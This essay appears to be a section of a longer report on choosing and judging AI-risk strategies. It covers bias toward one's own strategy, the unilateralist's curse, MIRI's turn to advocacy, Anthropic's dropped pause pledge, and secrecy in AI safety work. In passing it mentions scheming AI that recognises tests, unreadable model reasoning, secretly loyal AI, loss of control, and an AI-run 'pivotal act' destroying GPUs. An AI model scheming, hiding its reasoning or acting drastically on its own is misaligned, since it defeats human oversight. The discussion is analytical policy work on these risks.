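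Any estimate of the chance of a fatal misjudgement also relies on judgement. Companies have already made mistakes in training and containing their models, so further mistakes are likely. But nobody can infer from these mistakes how many future ones would be fatal with AI at the level of top experts, or how many of them Plan A's extra precautions would catch.

Researchers could learn more about AI's contribution to alignment research by comparing teams that use the best models with teams that don't. If the best models barely helped with the hardest problems, Lifland's argument would be much weaker, though the results would not settle what more capable AI could do. Since Plan A begins with a pause of about a year, governments could run such comparisons before deciding whether to let AI advance.

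## Deciding whether to change one's own strategy

Most people who compare strategies such as halting AI development, advancing it slowly, or developing AI at a careful company already work on one of them. They have to judge how good their current strategy is, and then whether they would do more good by working on something else.

### Why people misjudge their own strategy

People know their own strategy in much more detail than the alternatives. An alignment researcher knows what the next experiments might solve, but may know the case for a treaty only from a few essays. The researcher can then see objections to the treaty as fatal and objections to the research as problems still to be worked on.

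People also tend to join a strategy because they already believe in it. Suppose many people estimate a strategy's value, their errors follow a bell curve and average zero, and only the most optimistic tenth join. The average member then overestimates the strategy's value by about 1.75 standard deviations, although nobody reasoned badly. Colleagues are unlikely to notice the error, because most of them joined for the same reason.

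People who abandon a strategy can lose money, status and friends. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion. Someone with that much money in a careful company has a strong motive to believe that careful companies make the world safer. Advocates of a halt have less money at stake, but one who changed sides would disappoint donors and colleagues. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Such a split makes it harder for people on either side to switch.

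Experiments have found similar biases in other settings. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, and both said afterwards that they held that view more strongly.

Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had earlier chosen a division to support, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who believed someone else had made the same bad choice gave it about $9 million.

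Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement to the same lawsuit. When participants learned which side they represented before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

The participants in these experiments, many of them students, spent a short time on simplified cases. People who plan AI strategy know far more about their subject and argue with opponents for years, but they rarely find out whether they were right, so they have few chances to correct a bias. The experiments are a reason to expect bias among these planners, but they can't show how large it is. Supporters of every strategy are susceptible to it, so noticing it in oneself is a reason to be less confident, but not to conclude that a rival strategy is better.

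A 2026 LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's safety policy resembled the death penalty experiment. The participants broadly agreed that governments had shown little will to slow AI down. One critic concluded that people worried about AI should have campaigned for a slowdown from the start, instead of asking companies to promise safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such promises, thought the same evidence counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. Another participant changed sides and said the critic's view had held up better than their own.

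### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers disagree about how much a person should change their mind when someone equally well informed reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks both should consider the two answers about equally likely. The friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other answer just because it isn't $43, since that would assume $43 is correct.

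Thomas Kelly argues that this gives too little weight to the original evidence. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, the bill still supports the correct answer, and the friend who got it right has less reason to change their answer. But someone who has made a mistake usually feels just as sure as someone who hasn't, so even if Kelly is right about which friend is justified, neither can easily use his view to tell whether they are that friend.

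In the earlier example, a political campaign was better than a research project if it could make an agreement more than about 1.2 percentage points more likely. Suppose again that an advocate estimates the increase at 3 points and a researcher estimates it at 0.1. On Christensen's view, both should move towards the middle, but the ordinary average is 1.55 points, which favours the campaign, and the geometric mean is about 0.55, which favours the research. Moving towards the middle therefore doesn't settle which option is better, although on this view both planners should conclude that they have been too confident.

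On Kelly's view, the researcher could reasonably stay near 0.1 if the advocate had made a mistake, such as treating support for mild regulation as support for a treaty. But the researcher should be able to say what the mistake is. "I have thought about this more than they have" is not enough if the advocate could say the same.

People can also avoid the problem by refusing to see their opponents as equals. Adam Elga (2007) points out that people who disagree about one difficult question usually disagree about many related ones. A planner who expects superintelligence soon and thinks alignment is hard may regard someone who doubts both as a poor judge of AI, and so ignore that person's views on treaties. A fairer test is to compare how well each has predicted past events, such as new capabilities or votes on bills.

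The number of people who favour a strategy matters only if they reached their views independently. Suppose each person picks the better of two strategies 70% of the time. If three people independently favour a halt and one favours a careful company, the probability that the halt is better is about 84%. If two of the three adopted the third's opinion, it is 50%. Agreement among MIRI's staff, or among Anthropic's, is weak evidence for their own organisation's strategy because their views aren't independent.

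Dickens faced this problem when he recommended advocacy. His main worry was that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default. He doesn't understand why they believe this and says he may be missing something important. His recommendation is still defensible because he has some evidence from protests and doesn't know the skeptics' reasons. Asking for those reasons would be an easy way to find out if he is wrong.

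### The unilateralist's curse

Acting on one's own judgement is more dangerous when a single actor can affect everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning actors, any of whom could take a step that affects the others. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them needs to be too optimistic about it.

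Suppose five AI developers could each publish the weights of a model, and publication would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With twenty developers, it is about 88%. If the developers all relied on the same faulty test, their mistakes would tend to coincide and the chance of publication would be lower, but never below 10%.

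Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone, and describe three ways to apply it. People can discuss the decision and act only if the group agrees. They can defer to an institution or an accepted rule. Or, if they can't communicate, each can consider what it means that the others haven't acted.

Learning that other developers have rejected a step can reverse a decision to take it. Suppose half of the steps developers consider are good and the rest are harmful, and each developer recognises a good step 70% of the time but mistakes a harmful one for good 10% of the time. A developer that approves of a step should be 87.5% confident that it is good. If four equally competent developers have already rejected the same step, that probability falls to about 8%.

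Group decisions prevent more mistakes but also block good ideas. The table uses the same assumptions.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 99.8% |
| A majority must approve | 0.9% | 84% |
| All must approve | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring everyone's approval gives the decision to the most pessimistic actor. This may be sensible for something irreversible, such as publishing weights, but it could be disastrous in an emergency. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by allowing temporary changes without prior approval. Conformity would also have stopped some dissidents and whistleblowers who turned out to be right. Consultation takes time and can reveal plans that an actor has reason to keep secret.

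The unilateralist's curse hardly applies to a researcher who moves from one safety project to another, because a mistake mostly wastes the researcher's own time. It applies much more to someone who starts a public campaign that could turn politicians against everyone working on AI risk. People considering such a campaign should first ask others in the field, and should take it seriously if several have already considered and rejected the idea.

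### Whether to switch

A person who concludes that another strategy could achieve more can still have good reason to stay with their own, because the decision to switch depends on how much they would add to each.

Skill and retraining time can determine whether switching strategies is worthwhile. Suppose a researcher thinks advocacy is 1.5 times as valuable as research when equally skilled people do it. If she would be only 80% as good at advocacy as at research, each year of advocacy would be worth 1.2 years of her research. If she also needed a year of training first, she would have to work for more than six years, including the training, to accomplish more than she would by staying in research. If transformative AI arrived in four years, switching would have been the worse choice, even if her estimate of advocacy's value was right.

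Organisations face similar difficulties when they change strategy. After MIRI changed its strategy in 2024, readers of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired largely for their technical knowledge could do policy and outreach, which may need different skills. A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by the forum user Roko, later said that the work of changing strategy was much of the reason MIRI looked quieter from outside in 2024 than in 2023.

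The number of people already working on a strategy matters too. Dickens estimates that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as technical and policy research, so research receives over 90% of the total. Someone who thought research deserved 70% should want only about a quarter of its funding to move to adoption work. The people who would lose least by moving should be the ones who move. Dickens applied this reasoning to himself when he chose to study advocacy, partly because people with more expertise were already looking for neglected technical research.

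Spreading money over several strategies makes sense for a funder if extra money achieves less and less in each, or if different strategies would work in different circumstances. Suppose each of two strategies has a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe with the funder's whole budget and a 12% chance with half. If the strategies succeed or fail independently, splitting the budget between them gives a 22.6% chance that at least one works, compared with 20% for funding only one.

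That advantage disappears if the strategies interfere with each other. If each reduced the other's chance of success by an eighth, from 12% to 10.5%, the combined chance would fall slightly below 20%, and the funder should choose one. For example, a funder who supports both hiding data centres and opening them to inspectors may be paying each group to undo the other's work. Similarly, one organisation can't easily advise AI companies in confidence while leading protests against them, though two separate organisations might manage both.

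Spreading money also fails when a strategy needs a minimum amount to work. If each of two campaigns needed $80 million to have any real chance, a funder with $100 million would waste it by giving them $50 million each.

### MIRI's move from research to advocacy

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its main priority, although it continued to support some research. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI changed its strategy because it had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop the development of frontier AI for a very long time. Its new objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes that nothing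 less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

MIRI would probably not have changed its strategy if it had only wanted to protect its position. It gave up much of the work it was known for and had hired its staff to do, and *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reports two years of reserves and uncertain funding after that. One reader of the strategy update admired the humility it must have taken for one of the first alignment organisations to put policy ahead of research.

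But MIRI did not have to give up its belief that alignment is extremely difficult. It concluded that the problem was too hard for its own researchers and for everyone else, which is easier to accept than having misjudged its difficulty. People who are more optimistic about alignment can agree that MIRI's research hadn't solved the problem and still think other research will solve it.

MIRI's hope for an agreement is also open to doubt. Karnofsky argues that weak political will counts against campaigns for a pause, and this applies directly to MIRI, which concedes that its treaty lacks the necessary support. The US-China hotline and the industry's recent calls for a slowdown fall far short of a halt, so they only modestly support MIRI's decision. But MIRI claimed only that agreements had become more promising relative to research, so its decision could be right even if both are unlikely to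 succeed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability and pledged to pause if they weren't ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but stronger ones, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry instead of its own commitments. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

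Anthropic (2026) reviewed its old policy and found that it had pushed the company to develop better safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and governments had begun to require companies to publish some kind of safety framework.

Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to persuade others that AI had become dangerous, but they were too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic would eventually need some security that a company could not achieve without government help.

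Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the revision, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have greatly harmed the company with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thinks targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, and the security that the higher thresholds seemed to require was not achievable in time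 without something like a pause.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion called this a broken promise. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another believed that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that such claims probably had some truth but was surprised how few people could say who had promised what. Other critics pointed to the money he and Amodei stood to gain. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a question of trust.

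The old policy always allowed exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any competitor was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think the company nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it.

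They disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that openly dropping the pledge was better than either alternative. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate the extra risk from its models. They still think the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company still largely judges its own progress. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

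The new policy may be better than the old one, but Anthropic may still have misled people who relied on the old one. The critics' best argument is the timing. Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, so Anthropic dropped the pledge shortly before it might have had to keep it. He answers that changing it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why anyone should rely on the next commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through four more versions by July.

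In November Anthropic slowed down although no pledge required it to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. But the old policy implied pausing until the safeguards were ready, however long that took, and nobody yet knows if Anthropic would accept a pause that lasted years. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delays as costly, but the shares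 rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind.

### Ways to test a strategy

People who write down beforehand what would change their minds find it harder to explain away bad news. Dated predictions are also needed to tell whether someone foresaw an outcome or only claimed to afterward. After Anthropic dropped its pledge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that he had never had faith in the policy and asked others to notice that his cynicism had proved right. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to do so, but asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

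A useful prediction is much more likely to come true if the strategy is sound than if it isn't. Suppose an advocate is 70% confident that a campaign is working. She thinks a bill has an 80% chance of passing within two years if the campaign is working, but only a 30% chance if it isn't. If the bill doesn't pass in that time, her confidence should fall to 40%. An alignment researcher could similarly name a kind of deception that current methods fail to detect and a date by which they should detect it. By contrast, Amodei promised when Anthropic went public to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Outsiders can't check that promise until they know what would make the company confident.

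Anthropic's experience also shows that if failing such a test would force an organisation to stop its main work, the people who run the test are under pressure to find that the organisation passed. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore decide whether it passed. A milder consequence, such as a formal review of the strategy, also reduces the pressure, but it makes the result easier to ignore.

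The lawsuit experiment suggests that a funder could also ask reviewers to assess the evidence about a project before telling them whose strategy it supports. People can ask themselves whether they would choose their strategy today, with their present skills but without their past investment in it. If not, the only good reasons to stay with it concern the future, such as the time and money retraining would take.

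Surveys can show someone how unusual their ranking is. In late 2022, Räuker and Aird of Rethink Priorities surveyed 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 responded. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, so the survey covered the question a donor faces. Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 safety practices for AI companies. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and allow outside audits. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) had 53 specialists rate 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security.

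The experts in these surveys were not asked to choose between a halt, a slow advance and a national lead. Supporters of all three could favour outside audits, so near-unanimous agreement about audits is weak evidence of which strategy is best. The respondents had chosen to work on AI or its risks, and many probably knew and influenced one another. The first two surveys took place before AI could do much AI research. A planner whose priorities differ sharply from the results has a good reason to ask some respondents why, but not to adopt the average answer.

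## Why some strategies are kept secret

People can't check a strategy they aren't allowed to read. Some people who work on AI risk keep their strategies secret and say that publishing them would be dangerous. They may be right, but people also keep plans secret because they expect an outcry, want to protect a business or aren't ready for criticism, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

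### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous. A general idea can be too. Once physicists had the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb, a capable team could work out the details for itself. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also be hazardous, because an attacker has many possibilities to search through, and a defender who publicly worries about one of them shortens the search.

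The definition of an information hazard is very broad. It covers embarrassing facts about a person or a company, and Bostrom points out that a criminal faces an information hazard if someone may tell the police where he is. Calling a plan an information hazard therefore doesn't establish that secrecy protects the public, because one also has to know who would be harmed and how.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A rival who notices that someone is hiding an idea may likewise conclude it is valuable. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of open information are so large.

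### Five reasons to withhold a strategy

A security reason here means that publishing a strategy would help someone cause serious harm or get around a protection against that harm. Only some of the common reasons for secrecy are security reasons.

| Reason | Example | Security reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy contains ideas that would speed up dangerous AI | A better training method that alignment researchers discovered | Yes |
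| Opponents could block it | Inspectors' methods of finding hidden chips, or a campaign for a new law | Yes for the inspectors, no for the campaign |
| It works only if nobody expects it | A test that a scheming AI must not recognise | Usually |
| It would provoke a public reaction | A plan to disable other people's computers | Rarely |
| Its authors want to avoid premature criticism | A half-finished theory | No |

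A government that is hiding chips could hide them better if it knew how inspectors look for them, so keeping inspection methods secret can help prevent a catastrophe. Campaigners for a new law may also prefer to keep their plans quiet, but they can't claim that this protects anyone from a catastrophe, because a company that learned of the plans could only respond with ordinary lobbying.

A strategy that relies on surprise often needs to keep only one detail secret. For example, inspectors can say that they will visit without notice, and a developer can say that it tests its models for deception without publishing the tests. It is less clear how much to reveal about a threat. Bostrom suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union may have stayed vague about how they would act in a crisis because uncertainty made their threats more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want governments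 to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous AI project, because a misunderstanding could start a war.

Fear of the public's reaction could be a security reason for keeping a strategy secret if people were likely to panic or turn violent. More often, the fear is that people would object, and those whose lives the strategy would affect may have good grounds for objecting.

Wanting to avoid early criticism can be a reasonable motive for secrecy. Bostrom cites a study that found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. The quality of debate also seemed to fall. This supports debating drafts in private, but not keeping a finished plan secret for years.

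### MIRI's undisclosed research

The best-documented case in AI safety began in 2017, when MIRI started a new technical research programme. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that no research organisation had previously stopped publishing all its findings because of safety worries. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

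MIRI wanted to find a new basis for AI, other than gradient descent, that people could understand and align from the start. Gradient descent trains neural networks through a long series of small corrections. Soares called the broader aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

MIRI could not predict whether its alignment discoveries would be safe to publish, and finding out might take a very long time. A discovery might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for every result. That makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an alignment discovery of that kind would be safe to share. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but which the people who developed machine learning relied on heavily. Publishing a discovery like that could help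 others build more powerful AI.

This danger depends on timelines. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, an entirely new approach would have had no time to make AGI arrive sooner, and publishing would have been fairly safe. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

Most of Soares's other reasons concerned speed. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time that researchers could spend on new ones. He also doubted that outsiders would benefit much, because he thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism. Faraday, a physicist, filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations.

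He also wanted researchers to think freely. Some had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They said they thought more freely and came up with a wider range of ideas at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and consider its dangers before releasing it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impression, which doesn't show that they made more discoveries.

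Only one of these reasons, the fear of speeding up dangerous AI, is a security reason. Researchers' reluctance to explore risky ideas followed from that fear, but the wish to save time could justify secrecy at almost any research group. MIRI expected the policy to make hiring, fundraising and getting feedback substantially harder, but accepted this because it expected research to go significantly faster overall.

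MIRI still published some of its research. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlights two public theories from that year: Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Another researcher compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so outsiders couldn't judge the rest by it.

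In the same update, Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling back the research because it had made less concrete progress than expected. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work.

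Five years later, in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The dates make it unclear whether this was the programme Soares had described or a successor.

The project's failure doesn't prove that the secrecy policy was a mistake. Ambitious research usually fails, and it can be sensible to guard a result before anyone knows whether it is valuable. Nobody can say how the project would have gone in public, but there is no sign of the faster progress that MIRI expected from secrecy, and slow progress was one of the reasons it gave up.

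Secrecy also made the failure less useful to everyone else. If the theory was wrong, other researchers should avoid it, but if MIRI carried out the work badly, someone should try again. MIRI's update describes the project's aims but not its methods, so outsiders can't help find out which explanation is right.

### Yudkowsky's stand-in example

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds an aligned AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He would prefer a different act, which he does not name. Burning all GPUs would require an AI to send microscopic machines all over the world to find the chips, and making such an AI safe would be needlessly difficult.

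His explanation is that every known pivotal act is too extreme for public debate. An example he doesn't support lets him show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be while still telling outraged readers that he isn't proposing to burn anything. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He concedes that if it weren't an overestimate, the act it describes would be the right thing to do, and he could no longer deny advocating it.

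This is fear of a public reaction. Yudkowsky may also have security reasons, but he doesn't give any when he introduces the example.

The example works well enough for Yudkowsky's technical argument. A reader can take any proposal for aligning AI and ask whether it would work on a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs, and Yudkowsky thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail that test. The example is much less useful for judging the act itself, because people would need to know whose property the AI would destroy, how many people might die, and who would be in charge afterwards.

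Yudkowsky acknowledged in an online discussion that he didn't know how to solve the political side of the problem and couldn't imagine any leading AI company or its government knowingly going along with a pivotal act. One participant worried that the political problem would remain unsolved because nobody was working on it. That work is hard to do when nobody will name the act. The stand-in example was meant to avoid provoking developers, but another reader thought it could encourage a race, since developers who expect a rival to destroy their chips have a reason to finish first.

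### What AI companies withhold

AI companies have a commercial reason for secrecy that MIRI did not have, because their methods are worth a lot of money. They can also cite security as a reason. Axios noted in 2018 that OpenAI, in its charter, already expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, tried to inform the public about the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could lose control of their AI. One of its evaluators describes this work in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Every question METR asked had to be obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said they did not use designs that allow this. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of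 the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted before publication. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything. In one exercise, an employee had to avoid giving hints to his manager for three weeks. When METR could finally talk to more people, those people raised many considerations METR had missed. The essay doesn't say whether any of these changed METR's conclusions, so the essay is better evidence that the process was slow and narrow than that the companies were hiding a particular danger.

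Most of this information concerns how companies train their models, not what they would do in an emergency. But a developer's safety strategy depends on how it trains, tests and monitors its AI, so outsiders who can't see those methods can't fully judge the strategy. Critics also wanted a plan from Google DeepMind for what to do if those methods fail. If a developer keeps such a plan confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it exists.

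### The costs of secrecy

Mistakes are harder to find when few people look for them. Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw that each reader has a 5% chance of noticing. Ten insiders together have about a 40% chance of finding it, while a hundred outside readers have more than a 99% chance. If the insiders share the assumption behind the flaw, their chance is probably lower than 40%.

Researchers also waste time on approaches that others have already tried. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, only one works, and each takes a year to test. Two teams that divide the list between them need three years on average and five at most. Two secretive teams that each work through the whole list in random order need 3.85 years on average and could need ten. The teams could avoid most of this waste by sharing only a list of failed approaches, although even that could draw attention to a dangerous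 idea.

Secrecy can lead allies to hinder each other without knowing it. Suppose one group persuades data centre owners to register their chips by promising that governments won't use the register to shut down their data centres, while another group secretly prepares a campaign for that kind of shutdown. Owners will stop registering when they hear about the campaign, and neither group could have foreseen the problem. Anyone who acts on a secret plan also loses the chance to learn that others have already considered and rejected it, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

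People may give a secret idea too much credit because they can't test it and may assume that its owner has a serious reason for withholding it. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a potential donor believed that MIRI had withheld most of its work because of information hazards. A MIRI employee replied that this explained the closed research, but not the lack of a complete public list of projects and their costs. MIRI mainly wanted the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one. That may be a good way to run a small organisation, but a donor who mistook it for a security measure would have given MIRI too much credit.

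Secrecy can also become a source of power. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that access to secrets brings status and influence, so the people who have it tend to see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz also argued that openness makes a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime. Secrecy is more worrying for drastic strategies, because if a few people secretly prepare an act that would change everyone's future, nobody else can object, propose a safer version or hold them responsible until it is too late.

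### The case for openness

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would make loss of control and concentration of power more likely. If only a small part of one company knew that its AI could outperform the best human experts, those few people would have to decide whether it was safe, and only they would be in a position to use it.

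He used to worry that announcing such progress would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public doesn't. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, which might have overseen it, but not from the Soviet Union, its main rival. One reader pointed out that other American companies, and people who publish their models, don't have spies like the Soviet Union's, and asked whether announcements might still help them. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to those cases.

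AI 2040 Plan A goes much further than announcing milestones. Under its approach, which Planned Obsolescence calls total research transparency, anyone could generally see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. But nobody could copy the model weights, and customers' data would stay private.

The METR evaluator gives two main reasons for this openness. Scientists wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask for, so they could discover dangers nobody had thought of. Rules would also be much easier to enforce, because outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could check for themselves. If a company trained a model against its written reasoning, for instance, others could notice the mistake without waiting for a report. Companies would also find it harder to train an AI to be secretly loyal to them, which matters if governments and armies come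 to depend on that AI.

According to the essay, the drawbacks would be severe. Companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects that the world will probably have to settle for less, such as auditors working inside companies.

### The case for restricting publication

Critics of this openness worry that published research would help more groups build a dangerous AI. *AGI Ruin* argues that as researchers publish better algorithms, weaker and weaker groups become able to build one, and that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too. Publishing less would delay this but not prevent it. The AI Futures Project has replied that less publication would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

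Secrecy can delay a reckless group, but it can also slow safety research, and a rough calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose the group has a hundredth of the computing power it needs and never gets more. If published methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the group will have enough in 4.2 years. If secrecy means the requirement falls only by a factor of 1.7 a year, the group will have enough in 8.7 years, about four and a half years later. But if secrecy also slows safety research to less than about half its normal speed, researchers will have done less by the time the group is ready than they would have under open publication.

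The calculation also holds only if secrets stay secret and the reckless group is the main danger. Bostrom suggests that the further ahead a country gets, the faster its military secrets may leak, so a leading country that rushes to invent new weapons may only help others get them sooner. AI companies that race in secret could have the same problem. If the leading group is likely to lose control of its own AI, keeping its methods secret does nothing to reduce the greatest danger and leaves fewer people able to notice it.

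Publishing algorithms would be safer under Plan A than it is now, because inspectors would track the chips that most readers would need to run the algorithms. Without such an agreement, the case for publishing everything is much weaker. Kokotajlo's argument that the public should know what AI can do doesn't depend on publishing algorithms. A company could announce that AI now does most of its research, and report how often its safety measures fail, without explaining how it trained the AI. Outsiders would then know what to worry about, but would still need a way to check that the company was telling the truth.

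## Judging a strategy that cannot be read

Suppose a funder asks to see a strategy and the planner replies that it is too dangerous to share. That reply is some evidence about the strategy, but how much depends on whether planners with good strategies give that reply more often than other planners do.

Suppose 10% of planners have a good strategy. Half of those say theirs must stay secret, and so do 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 planners, 50 have a good secret strategy and 180 have a secret one that isn't good, so the probability that a secret strategy is good is 50/230, or about 22%.

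With these invented numbers, a plea of secrecy should make the funder more confident in a strategy, because only 6.5% of the public strategies are good. But a secret strategy is still far more likely to be bad than good. If half of the planners without a good strategy also pleaded secrecy, the plea should not change the funder's confidence, and if 80% of them did, it should lower it. Pleading secrecy is easy, so if funders start to reward it, more planners with poor strategies will do it.

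### Why silence can count against a planner

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free. The seller with the best product will prove it. Buyers then know that the remaining products are worse on average, so the seller with the next best product has a reason to prove its quality too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain, so buyers can infer that a seller who offers no proof has a poor product.

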